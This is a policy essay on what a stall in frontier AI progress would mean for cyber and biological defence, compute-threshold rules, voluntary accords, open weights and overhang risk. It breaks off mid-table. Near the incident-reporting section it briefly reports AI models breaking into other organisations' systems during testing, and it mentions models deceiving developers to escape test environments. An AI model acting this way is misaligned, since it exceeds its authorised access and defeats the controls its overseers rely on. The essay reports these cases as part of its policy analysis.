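They also think that restricting models can backfire. If developers train their models to refuse to look for software flaws, defenders lose a good tool, while determined attackers train their own models.

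Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), turns this into an argument against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a capability from spreading. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be greater if the government had neglected every other defence. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which many organisations can build separately. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

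The same essay explains why governments have done so little to build resilience. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the United States manages badly, whereas the president can restrict a few companies on his own. This difficulty is a serious weakness in the proposal. Resilience has no single point of failure, but a thief can still succeed by finding one hospital or power company with weak defenses.

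Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a different programme in 2025. To keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard the weights of models that could do great harm and build safeguards into the models. For rival states they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. They share Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of a single dominant power and disagree with them mainly about terrorists and criminals. A long stall would weaken their deterrent, because rivals would have no obvious target if a training run were small enough to look like ordinary computing.

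Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could help terrorists carry out devastating attacks, but she doubts that anyone can withhold it from them for long. She distinguishes between targeting the frontier, meaning the best model at a given time, and targeting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Training a frontier model takes a huge and conspicuous cluster of chips, while the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls every year. She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

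Toner thinks export controls on chips can work when they target the frontier. In a ceiling stall, however, the frontier is itself a fixed capability, so her objection to controlling fixed capabilities would apply to those controls too.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative starts from the delay between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. She calls this an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use this time to train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the newest models' skills into widely used security software, and plan for recovery from a large attack. Toner is not a security specialist and offers these as illustrations. AISI likewise describes the cyber lag it measured as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed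 models.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting before they publish a model, and forecasters can start it earlier by recognising that a capability is coming. Toner supports both, but she thinks it is a mistake to expect a delay to become permanent.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders had a buffer of about five months before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived with similarly strong skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access and held back the weights for two weeks. Two weeks may be enough to repair some urgent flaws, but it is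 far too short to replace a hospital's old equipment.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more fully what defenders could do with the time. It distinguishes between measures that change which capabilities exist or who gets them and adaptation, which reduces harm from capabilities that have already spread. Controls on models become less practical as the number of developers grows. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, and any rule that applied at a fixed level of capability would cover more small developers every year. Some of them will publish models without safeguards, some countries will allow it, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model.

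Bernardi and colleagues write that adaptation can act before someone uses AI harmfully, before that use succeeds, or after it has done some damage.

| Threat | Discourage or obstruct the use | Stop it succeeding | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in an election | Criminalise interference; check that social media users are human | Public awareness campaigns; tools that detect AI content or trace its origin | Investigate openly; rerun the election in extreme cases |
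| Attack on critical infrastructure | International justice agreements; better detection of intrusions | AI-assisted cyber defence; networks for sharing information | Backup systems; rapid repair plans; compensation |

Most of these measures don't require access to the best AI, so a government without a leading developer could take them. Many also help against attackers who don't use AI, which makes them easier to justify while the threat is uncertain.

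### What would a stall do for defenders?

While the frontier advances, new dangerous capabilities appear before defenders have dealt with the old ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one appears every six months, that followers acquire it six months later, and that a defence takes two years to build. Defenders are then always working on four capabilities at once, three of which are already widely available. Each is widely available for a year and a half before its defence is ready.

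If the frontier stops, nothing improves for the first six months, because the newest capability is still spreading. After a year, two widely available capabilities still lack a defence. That number falls to one after eighteen months and zero after two years, so the rest of a five-year stall would be relatively safe. If each defence took five years instead, defenders would not catch up until the stall was over.

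A stall improves safety because new capabilities stop arriving, though the last one may spread almost as fast as earlier ones did. A stall caused by flat budgets could also lengthen the buffer between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread, because followers take longer to catch up. In a deliberate pause, leaders could keep using unreleased models for defence, but developers outside the pause might continue to produce new capabilities.

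Toner worries most about speed. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a profound jump in capabilities, starting within two to ten years, and disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. This disagreement would matter less during a stall, when the fast progress that the project fears would not be happening and adaptation should work best.

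Some dangerous skills might still improve during a stall, though. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks, and a developer could do the same with a model whose general ability had stopped rising. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. A broad index that averages dozens of tests could stay flat despite such a change, so defenders would need to measure dangerous skills separately.

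The cost of using existing capabilities would also keep falling, so even if AI gained no new ones, attackers could afford to target small businesses and schools that nobody had previously thought worth the money.

### When attackers and defenders have the same model

A leader can normally help defenders by lending them a better model than the attackers have. Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools using an advanced model to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This advantage fades in a ceiling stall, though leaders could still use their extra chips to search more systems for flaws than an attacker could. When the models are equal, much depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

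That balance differs by field. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who examined how greater investment changed the balance in several military settings and found wide variation. Missiles, for instance, probably favour the attacker. Nobody can therefore say in general that a stall favours the defence, because that depends on what each side has to do, which differs a great deal between software and biology.

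### Software can be repaired

A flaw in a program is usually the same flaw in every copy, so one repair can protect everyone who installs it. At a ceiling, this lets defenders use up the supply of findable flaws. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that the best model can find, and each scan has a 30% chance of finding any one of them. If developers repair what they find, the number left after k scans is

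1,000 × 0.7^k,

or about 28 after ten scans and fewer than one after twenty. When a better model appears, it can find flaws that the earlier scans could not, and the work starts again. In a ceiling stall, no better model appears.

In practice, scans by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so some would survive many rounds, although an attacker with that model would tend to miss them too. Programmers also keep adding new code, but they could scan it before release, which attackers usually can't do. The security researcher Schneier imagines a similar future in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, where programs have no easily findable vulnerabilities, and thinks it would favour the defender for new software.

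Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports. A defender without engineers to do that work would gain less from the same model.

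But a repair protects users only when it reaches them, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 exploited this "patch gap" to attack Firefox for about $1,000 a time. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on preparation, and about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. They reported one of the flaws to Mozilla, which fixed it in its next release. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

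So even a defender as well equipped as Mozilla was exposed, and fixing bugs faster gives attackers more fixes to study. The remedy is largely procedural. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Both browsers now update weekly, and the researchers needed less than two days to build an attack. If fixes became public at random times and went out with the next weekly release, users would be exposed to such an attack for an average of 1.8 days per fix. With a release every two days, each fix would go out before the attack was ready.

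Real attackers can be quicker. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026) that his team had seen an attacker build an attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Against such an attacker, the average exposure with weekly releases would be just over three days. Many users also install updates late, so actual exposure times are longer.

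Some systems never get updates. Schneier points to old software and connected household or industrial devices, which often have no security team and sometimes can't be patched. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. A stall helps these targets only if someone uses the time to replace equipment. Experts interviewed by Axios expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, after two to three years in which attackers automate before defenders see the benefit. A stall much shorter than that could end before defenders had gained anything, while a longer one could let them reach the favourable period before a new generation of attacks arrives.

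### Biology is harder to defend

Scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to make enough of it, and then people have to receive it one at a time. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very good protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The defender would be even worse off if both sides had equally good models. In biology, a fixed set of capabilities could therefore stay dangerous for as long as the stall lasted.

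The list may also change. Some AI tools that matter in biology are small and specialised. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A stall would come from disappointing results or rising costs in giant training runs. Progress on small tools depends less on those runs, so it might continue while general models stopped improving.

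A biological attack takes more than information. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on each of these without restricting AI. Governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in the screening. Toner adds vaccines that work against many pathogens, factories that can expand production quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Many of these measures work without knowing which pathogen is coming, so they cover new pathogens as well as known ones. They also take years to put in place, and a stall would be a good time to do it.

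Toner thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun when she wrote, because companies' own tests suggested that models were close to helping novices produce known pathogens. She did not claim that adaptation would succeed, and she accepted that AI-assisted attacks could do enormous damage if the defences were too slow or the buffer too short.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if there were no adequate defence against some technology. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might destroy the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have come close if anyone could have made them from ordinary materials. His hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation is almost certain unless humanity becomes much better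 at preventing individuals from causing it and at making states cooperate.

A stall slows the development of new capabilities but gives more people access to existing ones. If society can learn to withstand everything leading developers can do when the stall begins, wide access is tolerable and the extra years help. If one of those capabilities has no good defence, it will go from being a secret held by a few companies to something a small group could use. A government would need to know which case it was in before the capability spread.

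Bostrom's remedies renew the fear of concentrated power. Policing strong enough to stop any individual from misusing a cheap technology would also be a powerful tool for a dictator, and AI would make that policing stronger. Toner raises a similar objection to indefinite nonproliferation, which would have to become more invasive as the technology got cheaper.

Pilz and colleagues suggest a narrower exception, in which governments would watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict those early, while building defences against the rest. Toner's support for limited, targeted delays is compatible with this. The restriction would have to come before anyone published a model with the capability. In a stall, the number of developers able to publish one would grow each year, and each would need a reason to obey the restriction.

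## Which current rules would still work with many developers at the frontier?

Governments wrote the current rules for frontier AI when a few companies made all the leading models. If a long stall ended with thirty developers in a dozen countries, including start-ups and universities, holding equally capable models, how well a rule worked would depend on what triggers it. The trigger might be the compute used to build a model, the developer's income, whether the developer signed an agreement, or how people use the model.

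### Thresholds for training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. An Illinois law of July 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute is a convenient first filter because developers can count it and it roughly tracks what a model can do.

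More models cross any fixed compute threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold per year, and divided the training share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017–2023. Their medians imply that 48 new models will cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 alone, almost one a week for European officials to follow.

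The EU would not regulate all of these. The Act does not cover developers that release a model only in China, and it may not cover image and video generators. But it might cover companies that modify someone else's model, and the forecast leaves those companies out.

The forecast matched the observed counts for 2020–2023, but the researchers had fitted it to data from those years. Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, which is consistent with the median forecast of 45 by the end of that year. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median forecast was 24 models by the end of 2026. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the current number at a handful. Either the forecast is too high or some developers have not disclosed their largest training runs.

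A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with an interval of roughly 6 to 35. The number stays steady because the threshold rises with the largest run.

In a ceiling stall, both fixed and relative compute thresholds stop covering the followers. Suppose the stall begins when the largest runs use 10²⁷ FLOP, a level that two models pass by the end of 2026 in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The relative threshold is then 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the Illinois threshold, and stays there because the record doesn't fall. But the compute needed to match the frontier keeps shrinking. The table shows how soon a developer could match the frontier while staying below each threshold, at three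 of the rates of algorithmic progress used earlier.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Below 10²⁶ FLOP (Illinois, or a relative line) | Below 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |

Newcomers' models would fall below the compute threshold, while the leaders' equally capable original models would remain above it. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold, but a lower one would cover many more harmless models. Kumar and Manning's data contained four models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 54 above 10²³ at the end of 2023, and they warn that many smaller models are missing.

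Compute thresholds work better in a budget stall. The leaders' training runs stay at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a follower with a tenth of the compute trains at about 10²⁶, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing even if spending does not, because older models still count. If developers added 32 models a year above 10²⁵ FLOP, the median forecast for 2026, the total would reach 141 by the end of 2028.

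A threshold set relative to the frontier would cover more models if the largest training budgets stalled while followers kept spending. Kumar and Manning's simulation includes such a case. For 2024, they fixed the largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the largest of 2023, while total compute kept growing. In the simulation, about 31 models then fell within a factor of ten of the frontier, twice the number for later years.

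Neither kind of threshold catches an advance that needs little training compute. DeepSeek built R1, which outscored o1-preview, on a model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. R1 was below the EU's threshold unless the added reinforcement learning took more than twice as much compute as that model. Extra inference can also raise a model's performance without adding training compute. Caputo points out that the Act counts the cumulative compute "used for training", a phrase that would need a very broad reading to include inference.

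The Act also lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. This route suits a field with a few well-known leaders. With thirty developers, officials would have to decide whom to test first, and most of the developers would not stand out by compute. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, writes that below the threshold, only a model's developers have to judge it safe, unless the Act's scientific panel steps in. He also expects small models to be easier to hide.

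Caputo thinks the present rules would remain effective in an ordinary "AI winter" of slow progress because there would be few new frontiers to govern. That is true of new capabilities, but he overlooks the spread of existing ones, which developers would reach one by one without crossing the thresholds. His proposal for a crowded field suits a stall better. Regulators would treat similar models as a group and track the methods that produce advances instead of every company that might use them, since there should be fewer promising methods than companies.

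China has proposed a broader set of triggers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October that would cover the technology behind models that were trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The ranking test would cover an excellent model that fell below the other two thresholds. It would work badly with thirty equally capable models, though, because differences smaller than the measurement error would decide which ten it covered.

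### Rules for large companies

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. The engrossed bill, an earlier version than the Act the governor signed, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer below the revenue threshold has lighter duties.

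| Duty in the engrossed bill | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | Yes | No |
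| Face fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Yes | No |

The revenue threshold makes sense while frontier models are expensive, because most developers near the frontier are rich and the threshold spares small companies paperwork that would do little good. In a long ceiling stall, a university or a start-up could own a model as capable as OpenAI's and have to publish little more than its release date, its intended uses and a contact address. Once the start-up could train such a model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have no obligations under the law. The affiliate clause would still cover developers that belong to large companies, such as those inside Amazon or Alibaba. If a budget stall drove out the weaker start-ups, most of the remaining developers would be above the revenue threshold and the law would cover them well.

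The fines are small for the companies that could incur them. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for counting as a "large" developer.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws apply to any developer in the world whose models people in those states can use. In principle, this would help with thirty developers in many countries. But collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American office or customers would be much harder, and a published model stays available in Illinois whether or not its developer pays. The bill also defines a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so it would not cover a laboratory run by a foreign state.

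The audits could grow with the field more easily than a government inspectorate, because each developer hires and pays its own auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither the California law nor the New York one requires them. Under the bill, auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, though a developer can require them to read it on its premises. They must also be competent in frontier model safety. Few people are, and thirty audits a year would require many more qualified people than three audits would. Audits begin in 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be.

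### Agreements among a few companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems found. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord adds no legal duty.

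The six signatories are Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, and five of the ten developers near the frontier in 2026. Amazon and the four Chinese companies did not sign. If thirty developers were at the frontier, the same five would be a sixth of them. Others could join, but they would take on burdens that rivals outside did not have, and voluntary restraint is harder to keep up in a larger group.

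CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Six companies that meet regularly can compare what their auditors did. With thirty companies, a customer or a government would have no simple way to tell a strict audit from a lenient one, and a developer could choose a lenient auditor.

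Government testing depends on similar arrangements. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine early versions of their models. In August the administration presented a wider framework for reviewing models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that only selected companies would see the details. Some smaller companies attended the meeting, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found smaller laboratories unhappy with the arrangement. Secrecy may make sense if publishing the tests would help attackers, but developers outside the group cannot follow rules they haven't seen, and most developers would be outside it if many were at the frontier.

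There are also few official testers. Caputo expects the priorities and approach of Britain's AISI to stay useful if developers change how they make progress, but he worries that it could be overwhelmed if frontier development spreads across more developers. He suggests automating the tests, offering them free or cheaply, and giving developers that take part a safety accreditation they could show to customers and insurers. This would give a small company with no safety staff a reason to take part, but a developer that releases its model for free and carries no insurance would have less reason to.

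### Published weights

A government can force a model off the market while the model runs only on its developer's servers, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside the United States or abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The order was crude, but it took effect because Anthropic still held the only copies.

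No government order could recall Kimi K3, because people have already downloaded copies that neither Moonshot nor any government can reach. A rule about open weights therefore has to apply before publication, to every developer that might publish. If thirty equally capable models are held in a dozen countries, any weights that the least strict country allows to be published can spread to the others.

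As of November 2026, the United States had no such rule for Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, describes discussions among officials about requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two Republican committee chairmen in the House had begun investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, and Zhou also counts procurement bans among Washington's measures. These measures might change which models companies and government offices choose, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

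The stronger check on Chinese weights may come from Beijing. Xi Jinping called for open-source AI in a speech in July, and many observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and argues that China has not decided how to balance the two. The draft export rules came two months after his article. They would not affect services on websites and apps, but could restrict the transfer of advanced models' weights abroad. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the proposed size limit. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

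If China adopted the rules, they could slow the spread of frontier models considerably, because nearly all the developers of the best open-weight models are Chinese and answer to one government. That concentration would disappear in a long stall, as developers in other countries reached the same level.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that the leading American laboratories don't publish even their old models, partly for fear of distillation, while they ask Congress for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. It proposes giving them the protection if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The evaluation is the part that helps safety, since it would happen before anyone could copy the files. But it would bind only the companies that wanted the protection. With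 many developers at the frontier, most would probably have no interest in cooperating with OpenAI and could publish equally capable models unchecked.

### Chips and cloud providers

Some rules apply to chip suppliers and hosting companies, so they don't depend on there being few developers. The most advanced chips come from very few companies. Models as large as Kimi K3 are so expensive to run privately that most people use them through a hosting company, even when the weights are open. Hosts include Amazon and Microsoft as well as specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. A government could require hosts to know their customers and cut off those who use a model to break into other people's systems, regardless of who trained the model.

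Caputo proposes a similar rule, under which cloud companies would report customers who used more compute for inference on a model than training it had taken, unless they were trusted or had permission. He concedes that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what its customers are doing, and that it would fail if dangerous uses needed only ordinary amounts of compute.

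Caputo's threshold would reveal a customer running a very large number of agents, but not one carrying out a single attack. A model performs very roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has about 103 billion active parameters, so it would use around 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a run of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one attempt on its simulated company network. If the model had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a customer could make about five million such attempts before the provider had to report anything.

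Watching for training runs becomes less useful as the runs get smaller, and a developer could also split a run among several sites. Kembery therefore wants regulators to look at decentralised computing and the security of algorithms and other valuable information, as well as big data centres. Caputo doubts that regulators should try to secure such information, because ideas leak quickly and a state that policed them would stifle research and invite abuse.

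Oversight of chips and clouds would do little to stop thirty developers from having a frontier model, but it could limit how many copies any developer or customer could run unnoticed. The largest operations would remain visible, and they matter most to the concern that one company or state could run more copies than everyone else.

### Dangerous inputs and the people who deploy models

A company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders without knowing which model, if any, helped a customer design a sequence. The same check works whether there are three frontier developers or thirty, and even if the customer used a stolen model. Customers can get around it by ordering from a supplier that doesn't screen, so the rule has to cover DNA companies in every country that has them.

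Data can also be a dangerous input. Caputo suggests that a government or trusted body could hold sensitive data, such as some biological data, and give access only to approved researchers, or apply stricter tests to models trained on the data. Nuclear and biological research already use similar controls. These controls would fail for data that are already public, and developers might replace restricted data with synthetic data. Where the controls worked, they would also limit small biology models that fall below compute thresholds.

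Duties on the people who deploy AI also stay the same when the number of developers grows. Alongside its rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates particular uses, such as running critical infrastructure or deciding who gets access to education. A hospital has to use a system safely whether the model came from California or from a university in Brazil. There are far more deployers than developers, but deployers can be located, have something to lose, and often have a regulator that already inspects them. The American disclosure idea would also work for deployers, and would provide some information about where open-weight models are in use.

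These duties don't reach criminals, or accidents that happen before a model is deployed. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own. To learn about such accidents among thirty developers, a government would need a duty that covers all of them and is easy to obey. Prompt incident reporting is the best candidate, and the Illinois bill already requires it of smaller frontier developers. But the bill defines incidents narrowly, and an escape from a test environment that injured nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the controls. A legislature could widen the definition to include near misses and drop the compute threshold for this one duty, so that a small laboratory with a cheap, powerful model would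 have to report them too.

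## What would happen when the stall ends?

Concern about a crowded frontier is mostly about the next advance. The stall could end with a new method that needs little extra compute, with one that needs a great deal, or with leading developers lifting a self-imposed pause. Far more developers could take part in some of these cases than in others.

### A cheap new method

Reasoning models are the one clear example of a cheap method ending a slow period. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute. The method worked at a tiny scale. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, an early version of o1 scored about 25% on AIME with probably a ten-thousandth of the reasoning training that o3 later received. DeepSeek's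 reinforcement learning for R1 took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model.

Almost any developer with a strong ordinary model could have paid that. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called early 2025 a "crossover point" because the new method was so young that several companies could get good results from it if they started from a strong pretrained model. Few companies had such a model then. After a ceiling stall of several years, dozens might, and a developer without one could start from an open-weight model.

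A cheap method would probably spread within months, as reasoning did from o1 to DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders would get very little warning. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so its staff knew about them for most of a year or longer before everybody else found out at the release. Outsiders couldn't use scaling laws to predict the new method either, because nobody has a scaling law for an untried method.

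Fewer developers would then be able to stay at the frontier. OpenAI raised the compute for reasoning training tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, and Epoch AI expected growth at that pace to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. Suppose a new method starts at 10²³ FLOP and also grows tenfold every four months. A developer that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP keeps up for eight months, and one that can afford 10²⁷ keeps up for another eight. Later increases may also bring little gain for the compute used. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference, an increase that was practical only because developers started from so little. So many developers could compete at first, but only the richest might remain after a year or so. Whether that is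 soon enough to limit the spread of a dangerous capability depends on how early in the method's growth the capability appears.

### A method that needs a great deal of compute

If the new method does nothing useful below an enormous scale, only developers with enormous clusters could use it, which today means a handful of American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the compute of the top American labs at about 16 times that of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. It cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. In the lag formula, those two numbers imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold per year, between the 8.4-fold and 30-fold rates used earlier.

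The idea might leak in weeks, but a follower would still have to get the chips. Governments would also get more warning, because orders for chips and electricity are hard to hide and developers would have to show investors some results before anyone paid for a giant training run. That warning would be shorter if a developer already owned the chips. New models would start to exceed the compute thresholds that followers could stay under during a ceiling stall.

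### The overhang argument

People who fear a sudden end to a stall often have in mind an overhang, in which chips and know-how pile up while nobody has a good use for them. Then somebody finds a new method, and many developers can apply it at large scale without the years of building that would normally come first.

On a flat budget, chips that improve 1.4-fold per year give a developer 5.4 times the compute after five years. If a tenfold increase in effective compute is still worth 9.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the jump when the stall ends would be roughly 7 points, about what o1-mini added on its release. If algorithms had also improved threefold per year and all of those improvements worked with the new method, the accumulated gain in effective compute would be about 1,300-fold, or 30 points, equal to two years of recent progress in one step. This case is doubtful because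 many techniques that suit an old method are useless for a new one.

The closest case to an overhang so far produced a smaller shock. In 2024 the leaders already had clusters built for pretraining, and reinforcement learning was using a small part of the compute available to them. The index rose by one step and then by 14 points per year, instead of jumping to the level the spare capacity allowed. Developers probably needed time to collect enough suitable problems for the models to practise on, which Epoch AI named as a possible limit on scaling.

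Spending might also fall during a stall, since a company that gets nothing from more chips has less reason to buy them. If budgets halved at the start, the developer would have 2.7 times the compute after five years instead of 5.4, worth about 4 points. Chips also wear out. If a tenth failed each year and the company replaced none, 59% would be left after five years. But a company with paying customers would replace them with better ones, so wear would matter much only if spending collapsed.

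Some deliberate pauses would preserve the overhang. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. Chips would keep arriving to serve customers, and companies could switch them to research as soon as the cap was lifted.

The strongest objection to a sudden jump by many developers at once is that somebody would probably find the new method partway through the stall. A method that works at small scale may produce noticeable results early, as the first version of o1 did. With dozens of capable developers searching, one of them would probably discover it and scale it up in steps, which would use up the overhang before it grew very large. The objection doesn't apply to a method whose benefits are invisible at small scale,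 but hardly anyone could discover or use such a method. A sudden jump by many developers therefore requires an unusual combination of a method that shows no benefit in small experiments and dozens of developers who own what counts as a large cluster. Cheaper chips could put that many large clusters in developers' hands during a long enough stall, but the present concentration of chips makes this unlikely in a short one.

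### How long would the discoverer be alone?

Amodei wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. Suppose a budget stall ends because a leader finds one of the rare tenfold methods. Its rivals learn of the method after four months or after two years, and then need three months to train a model with it. Meanwhile their own effective compute keeps growing, so they may match the leader's first new model without learning the method. The table shows how many months they take to match that model.

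| Growth of effective compute per year | Rival with equal compute, learns after 4 months | Same rival, learns after 2 years | Rival with a tenth of the compute, learns after 4 months | Same rival, learns after 2 years |
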